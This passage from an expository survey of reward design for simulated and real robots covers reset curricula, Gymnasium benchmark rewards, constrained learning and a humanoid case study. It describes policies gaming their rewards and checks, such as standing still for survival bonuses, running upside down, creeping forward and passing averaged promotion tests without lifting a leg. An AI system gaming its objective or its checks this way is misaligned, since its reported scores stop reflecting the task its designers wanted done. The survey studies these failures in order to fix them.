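where $d$ is the largest distance between selected points on the robot and the matching points on the person, $d_0$ is 0.3 metres, and $k$ sets how sharply the gate closes. If the person is flying through the air, the gate is nearly closed and the robot earns almost nothing. The baseline lacked other features of the full method as well, so those five runs don't isolate the effect of the gate. A simpler task with a ball does: adding the gate changed the robot's behaviour from throwing the ball to carrying it. The robot still couldn't get the ball into a raised box, because the shortest route to the goal ran into the side of the box. It succeeded once the researchers also rewarded it for following a path over the top.

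### Starting partway through

Popov and colleagues also tried keeping the reward the same and changing where the arm starts. They first let some attempts begin with the brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for all the staged rewards, and some policies learned the full task with rewards only for grasping and stacking. Policies trained with the sparse reward still didn't learn, probably because a policy that can stack a brick already in the gripper gets no reward when the brick starts on the table unless it happens to grasp it, and there were no starting states in between.

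They then began each attempt with a controller that could already do the task. It ran for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish, and then the learner took over. The learner therefore sometimes started just before the brick was in place, where a small movement could earn the sparse reward. When it started earlier, it only had to reach a situation from which it had already succeeded. With training attempts shortened to 50 steps, every run learned a robust policy from the sparse reward alone within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots.

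This stops the arm from earning points by hovering or flipping, because it earns nothing until the brick is in place. It also need not change the best policy. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy for one distribution of starting states is also optimal for another if both cover the same states.

Popov and colleagues tested trained policies from 1,000 random starts. The policies succeeded 99.2% of the time at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a brick already in the gripper and 95.5% at the full task, though the paper doesn't specify which training method produced them. If the full task were grasping followed by stacking, with independent failures, the policies would succeed about 97.4% of the time. Some of the difference may come from grasps that make stacking harder, but the time limit could also explain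 it.

However, the method needs a controller that can already do at least part of the task. A human demonstrator can serve as the controller, but if it is a policy trained with staged rewards, someone must first get those rewards right. Florensa and colleagues need no demonstrator because they work backwards from a single state in which the task is complete. They apply random actions to reach nearby states, train the robot to return from them, and keep expanding outwards from the states where it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. This requires a simulator that can start in any state. Random actions must also be able to take the robot away from the goal and back, which rules out tasks with major irreversible steps.

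They tested the backwards method on a seven-jointed arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock. Ordinary training with a sparse reward succeeded from about 10% of starting positions for the ring and 2% for the key, nearly all of them very close to the goal. The backwards method succeeded from much farther away. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made the key task considerably harder to learn, because distance is a poor measure of progress when the key has to turn one way, move forward and turn back.

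Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate the starting states automatically and mix them from the beginning of training. The gripper may start away from the object, beside it, holding it in the air, or touching it near the goal. Every task, including cube stacking, uses the same reward, which still has small terms for reaching the object and moving it towards the goal. Together these terms earn at most 0.2 points a step, compared with 1 for success, so a policy gains much less from stopping early than in the Lego task. The method still needs a way to sample goal states and workable grasps. In simulation, policies with full state information succeeded at least about 90% of the time at inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and inserting a drawer. Camera-based versions on a real robot succeeded 85%,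 56% and 15% of the time on the same tasks, respectively.

Another approach keeps the intermediate rewards but trains a separate policy on each. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated arm policies for tasks such as touching, moving and stacking a block. A scheduler switches between them during an attempt, and every policy learns from all the data. The touching policy may bring the arm to the block, but the stacking policy earns nothing for touching it, so adding the touching reward doesn't change what the stacking policy is trained to do. The arm learned to stack reliably, while ordinary DDPG failed completely. With the simplest scheduler, learning took about 5,000 attempts for each of 36 simulated arms, or roughly 65 million steps.

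All of these methods depend on the test for success, which can be wrong too. Popov and colleagues' test for a stacked brick checks only the position of the brick's centre relative to the brick below, so a brick that the arm is still holding in exactly the right place would pass, and an upside-down one might. Riedmiller and colleagues' test requires the block to touch neither the robot nor the ground, which rules out holding it in place.

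## Running and walking benchmarks that reward speed, survival and low effort

Researchers often compare training algorithms on the same few simulated robots, and HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid are among the best known. They belong to Gymnasium, a free software collection that the Farama Foundation maintains. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds and possibly thousands of papers have used Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots. Each robot's reward has only a few terms, so it is easy to compare what they measure with what the trained robots did.

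### The four rewards

HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that can move only in a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg, Ant has four, and Humanoid is shaped like a person. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages list the current rewards. In the table, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $u$ is the sum of the squared torque commands, and $f$ is the sum of the squared contact forces on the body.

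| Robot | Reward per step | Most that effort can cost per step | What ends the episode early |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | $v - 0.1u$ | 0.6 | Nothing |
| Hopper | $1 + v - 0.001u$ | 0.003 | Torso below 0.7 m, or tilted more than about 11° |
| Ant | $1 + v - 0.5u - 0.0005f$ | 4 | Torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | $5 + 1.25v - 0.1u - (5 \times 10^{-7})f$ | 0.27 | Torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |

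Otherwise an episode lasts 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds for Hopper, 15 for Humanoid and 50 for the other two.

The speed term is a proxy for running or walking. It measures how fast one point on the robot, or its centre of mass, moves in a fixed direction, but not which parts of the body touch the ground or which way the robot faces. The survival bonus, a constant 1 or 5, and the rule for ending the episode together serve as a proxy for balance. Only Hopper has a limit on tilt, so an upside-down Ant still counts as healthy if its torso is at the right height.

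The $u$ term is a proxy for effort, but its weight varies widely. A Hopper that runs all three motors at full torque loses 0.003 points a step, which it can recover by moving 3 millimetres a second faster. Ant's penalty for hard contacts is nearly as weak. The software clips each of the 78 force components to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so the penalty never exceeds 0.039 points a step.

The code has not always matched the intended formula either. Before version 5, a robot received the survival bonus even on the step when it fell, and in version 4 a bug kept Humanoid's contact penalty at zero.

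### Standing still for the survival bonus

A Humanoid that stays upright for a whole episode earns nearly 5,000 points without going anywhere. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots by randomly changing a policy's parameters and moving towards the changes that scored better. With the survival bonus in the reward, the method found policies that made the robots stand still for 1,000 steps.

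They thought these policies were probably local optima, and the arithmetic supports this. Before small penalties, a Humanoid that walks at 1 metre a second earns 6.25 points a step, so walking reliably earns more than standing still. But if it falls before step 800, it earns less than the 5,000 points it would get by standing still. At 2 metres a second, it has to last 667 steps to match that score. Early attempts at walking usually end much sooner, so a policy that has learned to stand loses points when it tries to walk.

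Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus was probably meant for policies that choose actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps the robot moving. Their own policies had no randomness and could stand still, so they subtracted the bonus during training and added it back for the final scores. The resulting Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points, which at the current weights requires a speed of at least 5.2 metres a second. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes the same problem and solution for Humanoid.

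The bonus also made published results hard to interpret. Mania and colleagues set the threshold for success on Humanoid at 6,000 points, and point out that earlier papers had used 2,500 and 5,280. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing up for half the episode, and 5,280 is less than 6% above the score for standing still throughout. Ant has a similar problem, because an Ant that does nothing earns almost 1,000 points as long as its torso stays high enough. In a comparison that Mania and colleagues compiled partly from other papers, the standard algorithms DDPG and TRPO scored about 200 and 0 on Ant after ten million steps.

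A constant bonus changes the ranking of policies only because episodes can end early. If $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, then adding $c$ points to every step changes the undiscounted expected return from $J$ to

$$J' = J + c\,E[T].$$

For HalfCheetah, the episode length $T$ is always 1,000 steps, so a constant per-step bonus would add the same amount to every policy's return. For the other three, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

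*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports two effects of the reward's sign in a method where a neural network supplies the reward by comparing the learner with a demonstrator. When the reward was always positive, the learner put off finishing the task because finishing would end the episode. When the reward was always negative, the learner tried to end the episode quickly. In the simpler tasks, this was enough to make it complete the task, even with a constant reward that carried no information about the demonstrations.

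Removing the survival bonus can therefore cause the opposite problem, as with the cart-pole policy that scored higher by driving off its track. If an untrained Ant picks each of its eight torques at random between −1 and 1, its effort penalty averages 1.33 points a step. Until it learns to move forward or keep still, an Ant without the bonus loses fewer points by ending the episode early. Designers still use the bonus to prevent this. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training robots to walk from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

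### Upside-down running and one-legged hopping

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses that the robot first learned to fall forward, which scored better than standing, and then to push off hard enough to turn the fall into a backflip, which scored slightly more. Once it landed on its back every time, wriggling forward from there was easier to learn than getting up and running. He calls this a local optimum rather than reward hacking, which he considers much rarer.

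The reward is still partly responsible for HalfCheetah running upside down. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that HalfCheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up. The controller was a planner that simulates many possible sequences of torques before each action, so the flipping was not a habit left over from early training. The researchers gave more weight to the body's inclination and stopped the attempt when the body tipped past 90 degrees. But such a planner looks only a short way ahead, so it too may miss a faster way of running that takes longer to set up.

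In another of Irpan's examples, a two-jointed arm called Reacher had to move its tip to a target. The reward was based on the tip's distance from the target, with a small penalty for effort. The network's random initial weights produced very large outputs, so most actions were the maximum or minimum acceleration, and the arm spun at great speed. Slowing it down would have taken several well-chosen actions in a row, which the policy never learned in that run. Keeping the tip on the target would have scored better, so this was a failure of training.

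Mania and colleagues trained each of their robots with 100 random seeds, which is unusually thorough. With the seeds that learned more slowly, some Humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. The reward contains nothing about legs or facing direction, so it doesn't directly encourage or penalise any of these gaits. It does increase with speed, however, and these robots had settled on gaits that earned reward more slowly.

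### Errors in the physics

Some odd movements depend on mistakes in the simulator, as when the robot in the DeepMind article hooked its legs together and slid. Contact with the ground is a common source of such mistakes. A physics engine calculates contact at separate moments, and a fast-moving foot can sink into the floor between them. The engine then pushes the foot out, and if the push adds more energy than the foot lost on the way in, the robot can gain speed by repeating the movement.

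HalfCheetah's physics engine advances in time steps of 0.01 seconds. The best algorithm in Mania and colleagues' comparison scored about 11,500 on this benchmark, which means an average speed of at least 11.5 metres a second, or 11.5 centimetres per time step. Rerunning the policy with a smaller time step would be a sensible way to check whether it exploited contact errors, since the speed alone doesn't show that it did.

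The model of the robot can be wrong too. Until version 5, one of Gymnasium's two-legged robots had a friction coefficient of 0.9 on its right foot and 1.9 on its left. Someone who saw it limp might have blamed the reward, but limping could have been a good way to walk on mismatched feet. Gymnasium's maintainer, the Farama Foundation, describes the robot models, which date from around 2012, as unrealistic.

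A simulated robot can gain speed by falling over, even when the physics is perfectly accurate. This is a particular risk when an algorithm designs the robot's body as well as its controller, as in Karl Sims's evolved creatures of 1994, which DeepMind credits as its example of somersaulting. Suppose the score is speed over a short trial. A rigid two-metre pole that topples moves its centre a metre forward, and its top hits the ground at about 7.7 metres a second. To prevent this, the designer would have to change the score rather than the physics engine, for example by letting the body fall and settle before measuring its speed.

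### Sixty examples and no rate

By 2020, DeepMind's researchers had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, their term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. They drew on existing lists and contributions from other researchers. Their article's sources include research papers, a tweet about a self-driving car and a Code Bullet video, which is the source for the robot that hooked its legs together.

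The collection proves that these failures happen in many kinds of task. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody counted the successful training runs or the unreported failures. People are also more likely to submit an example of a robot somersaulting than of one standing still. Irpan's view that reward hacking is the exception has the same weakness, since it rests on his own experience and stories from colleagues.

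Measuring how often robots learn to move strangely would require a fixed task, many runs and someone to classify every result. Mania and colleagues came fairly close with their 100 random seeds. Their method succeeded about 70% of the time on every robot except the two-legged Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. But they defined success by the return, so these figures don't measure how many of the successful robots moved strangely.

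### Is an odd gait a failure?

It seems unfair to call a fast robot a failure because it looks odd if the reward measures only speed. DeepMind's researchers accept this when the purpose is to test an algorithm, because the algorithm is meant to maximise the reward it is given, and an unexpected solution is a sign that it works. The researchers see the same behaviour as a problem when somebody wants the task done.

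The objection is less convincing for some of these robots because Gymnasium's documentation states goals as well as rewards. HalfCheetah is supposed to run forward as fast as possible, and Humanoid is supposed to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. A Humanoid that stands still has failed, and so has a HalfCheetah that slides on its back instead of running. A Humanoid that moves in the right direction while facing backwards is harder to judge, because its gait is fine if only speed matters.

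A policy with a high score can also have a fragile gait. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports that a policy trained on a version of Walker2D from nearly identical starting poses scored 2,459 when tested from those poses, but 10 when its starting joint angles were chosen from the full possible range. A policy trained on the full range scored 585 in that second test. Someone planning to use the robot would want to know both of the first policy's scores, though neither depends on how the gait looks.

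The best evidence that strange movement can cause practical problems comes from a simulated hand. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a hand with 24 degrees of freedom to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. A sparse reward worked only for the pen. With shaped rewards, one of their two algorithms achieved high success rates on all four tasks. However, the hand held the hammer in an unnatural grip, used its wrist strangely to unlatch the door and picked up objects with its fingers in an awkward position. The policy performed poorly when the researchers changed the size and mass of the ball.

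They then recorded 25 successful demonstrations of each task. The policy first learned to copy them, then trained on the sparse reward with an extra term that pulled it towards the demonstrated actions and faded as training went on. The new policies moved more naturally and performed much better with unfamiliar balls. Learning to move the ball took the equivalent of 6 hours of robot time instead of 98.

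Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the awkward movements and the fragility to the difficulty of putting human know-how into a reward. That is plausible, but they changed the reward and added demonstrations at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. For the pen task, they took the demonstrations from a policy they had trained for a long time on a shaped reward, because people found the task hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch.

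### Adding penalties

Designers without demonstrations usually add terms to the reward. A current robot-training library from mujocolab offers penalties for rapid changes in the policy's output, jerky commands, joints near their limits, electrical power use and a tilted body. It also has a reward for staying close to a default pose.

These terms cover things that Gymnasium's effort penalty misses. Consider a motor that alternates between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other:

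| Torque commands | Squared torque | Squared change | Squared change in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The effort penalty is the same for a steady push as for violent shaking. A penalty on changes in torque separates them, and the penalty in the last column, which corresponds to mujocolab's penalty for jerky commands, separates them even more. But both also penalize the quick torque changes a robot needs to recover from a trip.

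Mechanical power, another proxy for effort, is torque multiplied by speed. A robot that holds a deep crouch therefore uses no mechanical power, although a real motor would heat up. The squared-torque penalty does count that effort. Neither is a fully correct measure of energy use, and a policy may reduce whichever one the designer chose by increasing the other.

Most of these penalties are at or near zero for a robot that stands still in its default pose, so each one makes standing still more attractive relative to walking. Penalties can also discourage a robot from touching objects it needs to handle. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) deliberately made the collision penalty much too large in a task where a simulated arm had to press a button. They trained several policies at once with an existing method that rewards them for differing from one another. The policies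 stopped touching the button, and their returns ended up near zero.

Braun and colleagues also tried a method that searches for complete arm movements that press the button, then trains policies on the best ones. With the same oversized penalty, all of its policies pressed the button and earned much higher returns. So pressing the button still earned more reward than leaving it alone, and the first method had failed to find the better behaviour.

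Suppose, for example, that pressing the button earns 100 points and each collision subtracts $w$ points. An untrained arm that succeeds once in 20 attempts and has 10 collisions per attempt gains from trying, on average, only if $w$ is below 0.5. A trained arm that succeeds 95% of the time with one collision per attempt gains at any $w$ below 95. If $w$ is between 0.5 and 95, the untrained arm therefore scores higher by staying away from the button, even though the best policy is to press it.

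The ordinary penalty can also have this effect. Braun and colleagues used it with a method that explores by adding noise to the policy's parameters, and the arm hit the box around the button so often during training that the final policies tended to leave the button alone.

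## A humanoid whose training statistics improved while the skill was missing

Engineers guide a modern training run with more than a reward. They usually make the task harder as the robot improves, so they need a test of when it is ready for the next stage. They also need measurements of how well the trained policy works and, for a skill such as a kick, a movement for the robot to copy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) argues that each of these is a proxy that can look good while the intended behaviour is missing, and gives examples from training one humanoid.

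The simulated humanoid is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kg. Its policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one at the waist. Training took about 13,500 iterations, or 14 hours on a laptop's graphics card. It had four stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy. The robot learned to stand and walk in the first stage, to walk faster in the second, and to cope with fast arm movements in the third. In the fourth, it had to lift a leg.

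Bora worked alone, used a single random seed and never ran the policy on a real robot. Bora added fixes as problems appeared, so most before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of one change. They illustrate how a proxy can fail but can't show how often. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind them, though, and other groups have seen some of the same failures on real robots.

### Creeping forward on a command to stand still

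When the command is to stand still, the usual reward for tracking speed becomes

$$r = \exp(-v^2/\sigma^2),$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the robot drifts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres a second, or 12 metres a minute, still earns 0.85 of a possible 1. Bora's policy crept forward every time it received a command to stand still.

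For small $v$ the reward is close to $1 - v^2/\sigma^2$, so halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter. If drifting has some small benefit that grows in proportion to speed, halving the drift only halves the benefit. There is therefore always some speed slow enough for the benefit to exceed the loss. Stepping slightly forward may, for example, be an easier way to balance than standing still. Suppose that this is worth 0.8 points per metre a second, an invented figure:

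| Drift (m/s) | Tracking reward | With the benefit of drifting | With a linear penalty of 1.5 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 1.030 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 1.041 | 0.891 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 1.012 | 0.712 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.768 | 0.018 |

Without a penalty on speed, the best policy drifts at about 0.1 metres a second when commanded to stand still. A penalty proportional to speed makes standing still better than any slow drift if its weight exceeds the benefit of drifting per metre a second. Bora added one with a weight of 1.5 and then measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres a second, though the paper doesn't give the speed before the change. The penalty applies only when the command is to stand still. A walking body speeds up and slows down within every step, and a flat-topped reward usefully ignores this variation.

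The reward is also nearly flat far from the target. A robot that stands still when the command is 1.5 metres a second earns 0.0001, and speeding up to 0.5 metres a second raises that only to 0.02. A larger $\sigma$ would increase the reward such a robot gains by speeding up, but it also reduces the penalty for small errors. *HuB* (2025), on training a humanoid to hold difficult one-legged poses, reports a similar trade-off in simulation. With a tolerance of 0.15 metres, the robot followed one of the poses more closely than with 0.6 metres, but its supporting foot slid more. With a tolerance of 1.2 metres, its success rate fell from 100% to 73%.

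### The joint with no reward

Bora had copied a penalty on waist rotation from the settings for another robot, which turns by rotating its hips. The new humanoid has no joint for rotating its hips, so Bora removed the penalty for training on rough terrain. The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step.

The training log showed no sign of a problem. With the twisted waist, the robot earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% after the waist was fixed. The two rewards contain different terms, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The fall rates are easier to compare, and they suggest that the twist may have made walking easier. The reward didn't exclude the twist, just as the benchmark robots' rewards didn't exclude running on their backs.

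When a reward has no term for a joint, small side effects on the other terms decide where the joint goes. If turning it further always helps a little, it turns until it reaches the stop. Adding a penalty $\mu(q - q_0)^2$, where $q$ is the joint's angle and $q_0$ the preferred angle, gives the joint a resting place at

$$q - q_0 = \frac{b}{2\mu},$$

where $b$ is the benefit of turning by one more radian. With $b = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.05$, this is a full radian, which is beyond the stop, so the waist stays at 45 degrees. With $\mu = 0.5$ it is about 6 degrees. The offset never quite disappears, for the same reason as the drift: a squared penalty is almost flat near its centre.

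In Bora's final version, the policy receives a target waist angle and earns a reward for matching it. The target is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians in either direction. This keeps the joint available for turning the torso, which a strong penalty would discourage.

### A promotion test that the robot could not fail

For the leg lift, the robot had to follow a reference movement that started small. The software enlarged the movement whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. It did so seven times, at intervals of 41 to 44 iterations. The minimum interval was about 42, so the robot had met the threshold at essentially every opportunity. Yet the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), and both feet stayed on the ground.

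The averaging hid the miss. Suppose the test covers $n$ joints, one of them misses by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the movement, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$. The average error $\bar{e}$ then satisfies

$$\bar{e} \le \frac{\rho e^*}{n} + \epsilon,$$

so a test with threshold $\tau$ passes any miss smaller than $n(\tau - \epsilon)/\rho$. Here there were ten joints, the threshold was 0.25 and the lift took about 30% of the movement. If the other errors stay below 0.05 radians, the test passes any miss of up to 6.7 radians, which is more than a full turn. The 59-degree miss added only 0.03 radians to the average, and the log showed an average of 0.06 to 0.07.

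Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the ground is very unlikely to fall. Bora proposes testing the largest error among the joints the movement uses and checking the outcome directly. For a leg lift, the raised foot must carry less than 1 newton for some minimum part of the swing and reach a minimum height.

The real-robot results in *HuB* also suggest that average errors can hide a missing skill. When a Unitree G1 had to stand on one leg, an earlier method, OmniH2O, kept both feet on the ground and failed all five attempts, while the new method succeeded in all five. Their average position errors were nearly the same, at 32.1 millimetres for OmniH2O and 29.6 for the new method. OmniH2O's velocity and acceleration errors were about half those of the new method, presumably because a robot standing on two feet hardly moves. In simulation, removing a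 penalty for having the wrong foot on the ground cut success on two one-legged poses from 100% to 74% and 62%.

Bora also argues that a promotion test that never fails a robot gives no information about its ability, and recommends counting the failures. A count of zero doesn't prove that the test is bad, because the robot may have been good enough each time, but it is a warning that is easy to obtain. It also weakens Bora's claim that training exploits such tests the way it exploits a reward, because this robot didn't need to learn how to beat a test that passed everything.

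A stricter test can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting even a perfect copy of the reference movement. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but at half size the reference movement achieved only about 30%. Playing the reference through the joints once, without a policy, is a quick way to check for this.

The difficulty level can also get lost between training stages, because a saved policy normally contains the network but not the level it had reached. The robot had worked up to commands of 1.7 metres a second, but the next stage restarted it at 1.0 and didn't raise the speed for 2,000 iterations. Terrain difficulty also dropped, from 5.6 to 3.5. A comparison of rewards before and after would partly have reflected the easier task.

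### Pushing every robot at the same moment

Some of the measurements were wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward. Engineers often log results from training attempts, in which the policy's actions include exploration noise. In Bora's log, the lifted foot reached 61–69% of its target height, but without the noise the policy didn't lift the foot at all. Noise of about 40 degrees in the ankle had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. Logging more training attempts wouldn't have corrected the error, because they would have included the same kind of noise.

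The push test had a different fault. The software started a group of robots together and pushed them all after a fixed time, so they were all at about the same point in their stride when pushed. If $p(m \mid \phi)$ is the chance that a push of strength $m$ at point $\phi$ in the stride causes a fall, the test measured only $p(m \mid \phi_0)$, the chance at a single point $\phi_0$. The useful number is its average over the whole stride.

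In the original test, a push of 0.5 metres a second from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 from the same side knocked over 50%. Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is longer than a full stride:

| Robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
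| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |

Harder pushes now caused more falls, and a large difference between pushes from the left and the right disappeared. An engineer who trusted the first test might have spent days training the robot to fix a one-sided weakness it didn't have.

The shared timing explains why the first test was unrepresentative, but not why the harder push looked safer, since both pushes should have come at the same point in the stride. Perhaps a hard push at that moment forced a recovery step that a gentle one did not, but Bora doesn't test this.

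Another version of the test recorded the hardest push the robot survived in any single direction, although the claim was about every direction. The result showed no problem even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another side.

### Rewards for copying a movement

Many of the style terms in a walking reward try to describe natural movement. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, instead reward a simulated character for matching a recording of a person, or an animator's drawing, at every step:

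$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}.$$

Each term is an exponential of the squared errors. The pose term, for instance, is $\exp(-2\sum_j \theta_j^2)$, where $\theta_j$ is the error of joint $j$ in radians. Because the squared errors are summed, not averaged, a 59-degree error at one joint is enough to reduce the pose term from 1 to 0.12.

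Two further choices make acrobatics possible. Attempts begin at random points in the recording, so the character can practise landing a backflip before it has learned to take off. An attempt also ends when the head or torso touches the ground, and the character earns no reward for the remaining steps. Peng and colleagues found that difficult movements often failed without these choices. With them, the character learned flips, kicks and cartwheels.

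A recording contains positions but no forces, so it can include movements the robot can't perform. Bora drew the leg-lift movement by hand, within the limits of every joint. But with the leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the foot it was standing on, so it would fall over if it held that pose.

On Peng and colleagues' scale, missing the lift by 59 degrees loses about 0.57 points a step from the pose term, or 29 points if the lift lasts 50 steps. A fall halfway through a 1,000-step attempt loses up to 500 points. The highest-scoring policy therefore keeps both feet down and copies the rest of the movement. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none produced a policy that stood on one leg. Changing the reward weights can change which safe movement the robot learns, but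 it can't enable the robot to safely perform a movement that is impossible for it.

The fix was to add a lean of the supporting leg to the movement. Each degree of lean moves the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so a lean of 20 degrees leaves it only 2 centimetres horizontally from the supporting foot. With the lean included, playing the movement through the joints kept the other foot off the ground throughout. Bora then had the policy learn corrections to this movement instead of discovering it from the reward. A policy that had to discover the lean itself leaned by only 1 to 3 degrees.

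*HuB* uses a similar check and discards recordings in which the centre of mass is more than 0.2 metres from the supporting foot. This suits slow poses better than fast movements, during which a robot can be briefly off balance and still recover. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) criticises most learning methods for balance because they use the position of the centre of mass instead of a measure that includes its motion. A robot whose centre of mass is above the foot but moving quickly sideways passes a check based on position alone, but may still fall.

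Bora suggests that recordings of real people mostly avoid the problem, since the person didn't fall. That depends on how well the software transfers the movement to a robot with different proportions. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) transferred 21 human movements to a simulated Unitree G1 with four methods and trained a separate policy on each result. For 14 of the movements, the policies nearly always succeeded with all four methods. But in two long dances, one method put parts of the robot as much as 60 centimetres below the floor, and the resulting policies almost never completed them. With the other three methods, the policies completed the same dances at least 99% of the time. Tuning the rewards for each movement might have hidden some of these faults, and Araújo and colleagues deliberately avoided it.

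### Learning a style from a few seconds of a dog

Copying a recording step by step is too strict for a robot that has to follow changing commands. An adversarial motion prior rewards it for moving in the style of the recordings without saying which movement to make when. A second neural network, the discriminator, looks at pairs of successive states and learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the robot. The robot's style reward is

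$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's output. The robot earns 1 for a movement that passes as real, 0.75 when the output is 0, and nothing at −1. Both networks train together, so the discriminator keeps learning to detect whatever still gives the robot away.

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for a four-legged robot using 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd. They compared it with a policy trained on 13 hand-written style terms and with one rewarded only for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The table gives averages at two of the four speeds they tested. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower is better.

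| Style reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at these speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 and 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 and 1.41 |
| Learned from the dog | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 and 1.12 |

The policy with no style reward followed the speed commands very accurately by vibrating its feet against the ground, too violently for anyone to try it on the real robot. The dog-like policy was slower than commanded but used the least energy for its speed. It also worked on the real robot and switched gaits as it sped up, as dogs do.

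This saves the designer from having to define natural movement, but it assumes that the animal's movement suits the robot and the job. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) object in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that imitation limits a robot to the recorded movements. That is a little too strong for motion priors, since Escontrela and colleagues' robot followed speeds and sharp turns that the dog had not shown. But a few seconds of recorded trotting don't show how to climb stairs or carry a load.

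The discriminator is also a proxy, and its score depends only on the inputs it receives. According to *ADP* (2026), motion priors for humanoids still mostly compare positions and velocities. *ADP* proposes comparing features of the dynamics instead, to also encourage the robot to respond realistically after a push.

### Limits instead of penalties

Some terms in a walking reward are meant as limits. For example, a motor can safely produce torque up to a certain level, and a designer may not care how much the robot uses below that. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps such limits out of the reward and searches for the highest-return policy that satisfies them. Kim and colleagues point out that a limit has physical units and can often be taken directly from the robot's specifications, while a reward weight has no obvious meaning. They trained seven legged robots with only three reward terms,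 adjusting one weight between robots.

One common method subtracts a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, use it to limit a small humanoid's energy consumption. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J - \lambda\,(C - b),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $C$ the expected energy cost and $b$ the limit. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when it has energy to spare. The designer chooses $b$ and leaves $\lambda$ to the algorithm.

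A limit on a total or an average can miss a brief violation, as the leg-lift test did. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies limits at every step. When the robot breaks one, training reduces all its later rewards by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation. If each violation removes 25%, five in a row leave 24% of the later rewards. The fraction has to start small, because the robot learned nothing when every violation removed all the later rewards. This was probably because an untrained robot breaks some limit almost immediately.

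In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) extended this method to a Unitree G1. They set much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, because the legs have to react to rough ground. The robot starts to lose later rewards when it reaches 70% of a limit. The table compares four of their policies. The action rate measures how quickly the policy changes its commands to the joints.

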